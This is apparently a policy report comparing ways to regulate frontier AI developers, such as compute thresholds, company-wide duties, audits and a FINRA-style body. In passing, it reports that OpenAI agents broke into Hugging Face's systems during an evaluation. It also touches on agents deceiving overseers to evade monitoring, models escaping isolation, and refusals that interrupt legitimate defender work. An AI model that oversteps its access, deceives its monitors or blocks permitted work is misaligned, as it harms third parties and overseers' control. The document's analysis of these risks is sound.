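At this rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 27 months. The estimate is rough, and the study's range for the halving time allows anything from a year and a half to nearly four years. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models with any particular dangerous ability, even if no developer tries to stay below it. It will still cover the largest new models, where new abilities usually first appear.

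There is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of a developer keeping a model's training below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to escape a law. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25, but it was finished before the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025, and DeepSeek's limited supply of chips is a simpler explanation. Many developers have exceeded the EU threshold, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

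The lack of evidence of avoidance is only mildly reassuring. Researchers could look for models bunching just below a threshold, as they did with banks that shrank just before the end of the year. If developers trained eight models slightly below the threshold and eight slightly above it in the year before a law, but twelve below and four above in the year after, some of them were probably stopping short. But most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a model is just above or just below the threshold. The EU also couldn't fine these developers until August 2026. A company that wants the best model would usually lose more by using less compute than by complying.

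### Limits on Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra apply to one ability of one model, and they are company policy rather than law. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

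The evidence for Astra's ability is fairly strong. It got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released Astra widely but trained it to refuse advanced cyber work. A small group of testers could use it for such work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access later to people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help, while its predecessor refused 59 percent. OpenAI chose the attempts and published the result itself, and real attackers' attempts may be easier or harder to refuse. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate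 work, including work by defenders.

A company that writes its own limits can also loosen them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as an important source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access quickly. But the company would suffer if a customer used Astra in a serious attack, so its incentives are less one-sided than those of a bank whose losses fall on a deposit insurer.

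Limits on customers do not restrict what a model does inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. No customer was involved. OpenAI responded with measures that resemble a rule on the firm. It paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its training systems better, expanded its monitoring and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

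### How soon downloadable models catch up

Anyone can copy a freely downloadable model, and its developer can't later withdraw it or monitor its users. A limit on Astra therefore loses much of its value once someone publishes a model that is about as good at cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that such abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag for cyber abilities at four to seven months. If that lag holds for Astra, a downloadable model will match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. The date could easily be later, because Astra was an unusually large improvement and the lag is an average over earlier models. Models with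 the same test score may also perform differently in real attacks, which take many more steps.

The lag measures how long the restriction can matter, not how much leakage there is. Other developers would have caught up with Astra even without OpenAI's limits, and perhaps sooner, since they could have studied its answers. To measure leakage, researchers would need to know how many of the people OpenAI refused then used another model to do the same thing, and nobody has published that figure.

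A few months can still help if defenders use them well. Suppose testers find and fix 50 serious flaws a month that attackers with the same model would also have found. They will have fixed 200 after four months and 350 after seven. The benefit depends on how quickly organizations install the fixes, and hospitals and small firms can take much longer to install a fix than testers take to find the flaw.

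Chip controls may also lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies make many of the best downloadable models. If the controls slow those companies down, OpenAI's restriction will stay useful for longer. The two rules would then be complements in Dávila and Walther's sense, and judging either one alone would understate its value. If Chinese companies can rent enough chips abroad, this benefit is small.

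### The EU ban on intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. An amendment to the AI Act added the bans, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The bans depend on what a system does, regardless of how much computing power it took to train.

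The lag doesn't help regulators here, because developers have offered capable image models for free download since 2022, and the bans can't remove the copies people already have. The bans may still work reasonably well, because many people who make such images use a website or phone app that does it in a few seconds. If these services disappear, some will install software on their own computers, but others won't take the trouble. Like the EU's limits on retail bets, the bans aim to protect particular people, so each image they prevent is a gain.

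If fewer such apps were on sale in Europe, that would show the ban had passed the product test. Regulators would need to survey possible victims before and after December 2026 to learn whether fewer people were harmed, since complaints might rise simply because people learned that the images were illegal.

### Comparison groups and measures of harm

Almost everything known about these rules comes from watching one company or one country over time. The export controls applied to every advanced chip sold to China, so there is no similar group of unaffected Chinese buyers for comparison. Only OpenAI restricted Astra, and no other model was as capable at the time. The explanation for GPT-5's lower training compute comes from outside estimates of what OpenAI was doing.

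The November 2026 chip rule may allow a better study. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with US ties. Researchers could compare chip imports in these countries with imports in others that were also building data centres, such as India. If shipments fall in Malaysia and rise by nearly as much in a neighbouring country without the requirement, most of the trade has moved. The comparison would miss the effect of the limit on renting to Chinese companies, because that limit applies in every foreign country at once.

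The US government says it restricted chip exports to slow China's weapons programmes and surveillance, but the available figures measure chips, revenue and computing power. Even a good study of chip shipments would not show whether the controls had achieved that aim. The Chinese army might need only a small fraction of the country's AI chips and could get priority over other users. In that case, the controls could halve China's total supply and hardly affect military work, while making chatbots slower for everyone else. Cyberattacks are also hard to count, because victims often keep quiet and investigators can rarely tell which AI model an attacker used, if any.

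## Proposals to regulate AI developers as institutions

Limits on customers could not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued that laws on the most advanced AI should apply mainly to the companies that build it. Their argument is about the trigger, the condition that decides whom a law covers, and they leave open how strict the law should be. A company might only have to publish information about its riskiest activities, or it might face constant inspections, as nuclear power plants do.

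### The case against other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on a rough proxy for danger, but they think training compute is becoming a worse one. Models like o1 perform better when given more time to think, which a training threshold doesn't measure. It is also hard to say what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on its final training run, 2 × 10^25 on an earlier run that crashed, and 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial training data. The model is above a threshold of 10^26 if the law counts everything, and below it if the law leaves out either the crashed run or the artificial data. States could answer such questions differently. Developers would have a reason to arrange their counts to stay below the threshold, and regulators might spend a lot of time auditing those counts without making anyone safer.

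Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might also own a very capable agent that contains no information about biological weapons and a weaker model that contains a lot. Each could look acceptable alone, but the company could combine them, much as a bank can combine approved products into something a regulator would have refused.

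Rules on uses have a different problem, which is that users can rarely detect whether a model learned during training to deceive people, and they may be the people it deceives. Rules on uses also affect far more people than rules on developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that under Texas's HB 1709, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

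A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. But researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the ability may appear partway through training, when it is hardest to test for. Such a law could also discourage developers from testing. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing an ability that brings $200 million of extra duties. The developer would save $65 million on average by not testing. This is a serious problem because the public gets most of its information about these risks from the developers. A separate duty to test would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing, but the law would then need some other way to decide who has to test.

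Ball and Ramakrishnan use finance as a precedent because financial products change quickly and depend on the firm behind them. If a bank's procedures fail, a safe product can quickly become risky. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can sensibly approve drugs one at a time. They think AI is more like banking, since developers keep running and changing their systems while attackers look for new ways to manipulate those systems. This is a good reason to consider rules on institutions, but it doesn't show that such rules work, and banks got around theirs with conduits and optimistic risk models.

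### A trigger of $1 billion

The sample law in their paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a law could instead count only spending on computing. A high threshold spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate on a few large ones. Regulators also wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model. A covered company could report regularly on any major new abilities it finds, and report separately before any decision likely to add a lot of risk, whether it calls that decision a release or an update.

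One objection is that a developer could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in bank regulation. They also think an attempt would be obvious, since only five to ten US firms are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for the largest developers, because a company that spent $10 billion a year would have to divide itself into at least ten companies that shared their results but had no common owner.

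The reply is weaker if a company relabels its spending instead of splitting up. The sample definition depends on the purpose of the research, so a company that spent $1.6 billion could describe $700 million of it as work on advertising software and report only $900 million. Common-control tests wouldn't help, because there is only one company. Two independent companies could also spend $600 million each on a joint model and both stay below the threshold. A regulator would need to check the accounts and count joint projects, although this is probably easier than checking how a developer counted its training operations.

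A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules because the newest systems would pose additional risks. That justifies the rules but doesn't make them sufficient. Estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months. If the cost falls as fast, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in two years. A spending threshold will usually cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability, but not the later ones.

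### What three states have enacted

No state has adopted a spending trigger. California, New York and Illinois instead consider both the compute used to train a model and the size of the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. This includes the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its business among them.

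Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a similar combination, a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, a sensible intermediate step. The four invented companies below show how the results differ from those under Ball and Ramakrishnan's own trigger.

| Company | Under the $1 billion spending trigger | Under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion on AI research, has $100 million of revenue, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Lighter duties only |
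| Spends $3 billion, has $5 billion of revenue, and trains many models, none with more than 5 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Spends $400 million, has $2 billion of revenue, and trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Not covered | Full duties |
| Spends $50 million, has $10 million of revenue, and trains a small model that is unusually good at cyberattacks | Not covered | Not covered |

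Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how much AI a company can build. A new developer could have rich investors and few customers, and critics of regulating developers as institutions worry about this kind of company. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan has to cover the company's internal governance, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessments it makes of the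 risks from internal use, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, mainly to publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois copied its thresholds and most of its duties but changed how the state enforces them.

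| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
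| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law looks most like financial supervision. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about itself. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The department that regulates New York's banks and insurers will run the system and charge developers for its costs, and it can add reporting requirements. But the act doesn't let officials block a model because they think it is too dangerous.

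Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including anything the developer has redacted from published documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with only limited redactions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer may choose and pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.

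The audit checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own plan. The developer decides in that plan which abilities count as dangerous, so a company with lax standards could pass easily. German banks had similar freedom when they estimated the risks that determined their capital requirements. The Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. That assessment may reveal carelessness but won't necessarily show that the standards are too low.

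All three laws define a reportable incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified either, unless the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The laws also tie developers' duties to individual models more than Ball and Ramakrishnan would like. A large developer's plan has to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it can leave out a smaller model that is just as dangerous.

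A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the large category, and much less for the leaders. Bad publicity may matter more to them than the penalty. There is little evidence so far on whether these laws change what developers do. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, and Illinois's in 2029.

### The White House accord

In 2026 the federal government first tried restricting individual models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after its release and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

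On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor would assess the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the message to the companies as "police yourselves". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

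The accord resembles an institution rule because it covers controls across the company, including during training. But it applies only to companies that signed it, and it sets no penalty for ignoring it. A company that falsely told the public that it followed the accord might still have broken the law against deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The commission is already investigating several AI companies.

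On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work a month before the standards they have to check are due. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

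More federal action is possible. In October Trump set up a task force to coordinate AI policy, with a report due in 120 days. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress that would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors.

### A self-regulatory body for AI

US brokers already have a regulator that combines private and public power. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and can overrule it.

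In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He thinks competition is the main obstacle to safety. A developer that tests for longer releases its models later and may lose customers, so each developer has a reason to test less than it would if its rivals had to test too. Compulsory membership would hold them all to the same standard. The body could also pay engineers more than the government can, and update its tests without waiting for Congress.

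Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal for an institution modelled on FINRA in July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The plan therefore puts a product rule inside the institution. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another plan of this kind, with the SEC as supervisor. The September accord didn't create such a body.

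Thomas gave more detail in July. Any developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body, and models for internal use would also need to pass safety tests. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and the government could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce a good one. US companies could run a downloadable model only if it was registered as having passed the tests. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would still get hold of banned models, but thinks business customers account for most use and much of the risk.

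Nguyen and colleagues, in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, worry about companies paying the people who evaluate them, as bond issuers pay rating agencies. They want funders outside the industry to pay for the standards that define a safe model, and developers to pay for shared testing equipment. They also want developers to commit funding and access to their models for several years, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

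This warning also applies to Illinois's audits and the White House accord. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million in later fees, even though no payment formally depends on the result. Thomas would pay testers through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer provides much of the money. This would weaken the link between a test result and the tester's income, although the industry as a whole would still pay.

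The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that self-regulation would last. US stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but Congress gave the SEC much more control over them in 1975. An AI body that could block a model would face the same pressure toward government control, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to private organisations. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. More government review would protect companies from unfair decisions, but it would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

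The effect of a delay depends on whether the developer can release the model in the meantime. If it must wait for approval, a two-month appeal costs it two months of sales. If it can release the model first, the public bears the risk during the appeal, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Cato's objection is less of a problem for a body that only writes standards and carries out audits, but such a body could do less in an emergency.

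Cato would prefer several specialised bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. A technical centre in the Commerce Department would set minimum standards and decide which models to cover. This would put experts in charge of each danger, but developers might try to have their models regulated by the most lenient body. It could also miss dangers that span more than one body's area, such as a capable agent paired with a weaker model that can supply information about biological weapons.

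### Approving models one at a time

Hassabis's plan borrows from drug approval as well as from FINRA. Approval requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, so a regulator doesn't have to prove harm first. This is useful when a single release could do irreversible damage.

It is hard to define what a regulator has approved when it approves an AI model. A drug company tests a fixed dose of a fixed substance, but a developer can give the same model more computing time per task, connect it to new tools or run hundreds of copies together. If a developer changes its model every two weeks and each review takes 30 days, a regulator that reviews every change will fall further and further behind unless it conducts several reviews at once. A regulator that reviews only major changes has to define "major", which is one of the problems Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

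Nguyen and colleagues prefer to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a test result can go out of date as soon as the model changes. But good procedures don't guarantee a safe model, and a regulator may still want to test an unusually dangerous model directly. Approval before public release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company. Thomas's plan therefore requires tests before internal use and has staff audit how developers choose their data and train their models. The audits regulate the company itself, and the plan includes them because approval alone wouldn't cover what happens during training.

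### Capital against misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A government could require developers to hold money in proportion to the damage such a model might do, as banks hold capital against bad loans. The three state laws don't require this. The money could pay victims and would give the owners more to lose.

Liability would work best for losses that a company could pay. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital group's computers and causes $200 million of damage, a developer with enough capital or insurance can compensate the hospitals, and it has a good reason to prevent the next incident.

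The incentive fails when the damage is much larger than the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can gain $3 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion, so they do better by releasing early. If the government made them put in another $20 billion, their expected loss would rise only to $1.2 billion. Waiting would become the better choice only if they had more than $300 billion at stake. Thomas makes the same point about lawsuits, which can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could ever pay for.

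Insurance has a similar limit. Thomas reports that private US nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on one commercial aircraft, and the government provides a further layer. If a catastrophe killed many people, money could not undo the deaths. Capital lets a bank survive a loss and keep operating, but a developer's survival after such a disaster would do little for the victims.

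Regulators would also need to estimate the risk. If the required amount equaled the chance of a disaster times the damage, a developer that put the chance at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred would need 90 percent less money. Nobody outside the company could easily show that the estimate was wrong, because catastrophes are too rare to check it against. German banks understated the risk of ordinary company loans even though regulators could later compare their estimates with thousands of actual defaults.

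Safeguards that work whatever a model does wrong might be a closer equivalent to bank capital. Capital absorbs losses from any product. Similarly, isolating a training system from the internet limits the damage from many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody predicted. A regulator can inspect that isolation without needing an agreed probability of disaster, although a capable enough model might find a way out.

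### How far the analogy with finance holds

Some differences between banks and AI developers strengthen the case for institution rules. A bank can sell its mortgage securities without changing its company loans, but the abilities of a general-purpose model are much harder to separate. The skill that helps a model find a security flaw also helps it repair one, so a developer that removed the skill would lose both uses. Training the model to refuse certain requests leaves the ability in place, so it still matters how safely the company handles the model.

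AI risk also spreads differently from banking risk, which passes between banks mainly through debts and forced sales. Many organisations may depend on the same AI system, so one successful attack on it could affect them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. A well-run developer could prevent many failures at once, which is a good reason to supervise developers closely even if each use of their systems looks harmless.

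AI has no agreed measure of total risk, which weakens the analogy more seriously. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and nothing in AI corresponds to a bank's capital ratio. Capital ratios are imperfect, but they let a regulator set a limit and see whether a bank has crossed it. An AI regulator can require a company to have a plan, but it can't yet say how much total risk the plan should allow.

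The best evidence for regulating financial institutions as a whole comes from banks that had more of their owners' money at stake. AI laws so far require disclosure and audits instead, and there is much less evidence that these make a whole bank safer. The evidence from finance therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's choice of whom to regulate more strongly than the duties states have imposed.

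The small number of frontier developers would both help and hinder regulation. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Supervisors could get to know each member well, and few could escape notice. But each would have a lot of political influence, and supervisors might depend on them for expertise and future jobs. Researchers would also struggle to measure the rules' effects, because almost no similar companies would be outside the rules for comparison.

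### Where capability-specific rules still help

A rule on institutions can require companies to look for dangers without setting a limit on how much danger is acceptable. SB 53, for example, lets each large developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A capability-specific rule can set a minimum standard for everyone. This is easiest when people agree on the harm, as with the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A regulator doesn't need to know a company's total risk to decide that it shouldn't sell such a service, and many of the sellers are too small to be covered by a law on frontier developers.

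The case for restricting a specific ability, whoever develops it, is also strong when the ability is dangerous and easy to copy. If a rule on banks pushes three-quarters of the restricted mortgages to other lenders, it still prevents the remaining quarter. But one small company that publishes a model capable of helping with biological weapons could supply everyone who wants it. Even if all the largest developers obeyed their rules, most of the protection could disappear within months. A law against publishing such models would need to cover small developers too and take effect before the model was online.

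Some capability-specific rules can work after someone has already used a model. Someone who gets instructions for a dangerous virus from a downloaded model may still need to order DNA from a laboratory supplier, and a law could make suppliers check those orders whichever model the customer used. Cyberattacks often require no comparable purchase, so the alternative is to repair vulnerable systems quickly.

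Combining the two kinds of rule would also reduce developers' incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, which worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. A law could use company size to decide who must test, and test results to decide who has extra duties. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk has to pass further tests before release. In the earlier calculation, the developer could no longer save $65 million on average by not looking. It might still run a weak test and hope to find nothing, so an outside tester would need to design or repeat the most important tests.
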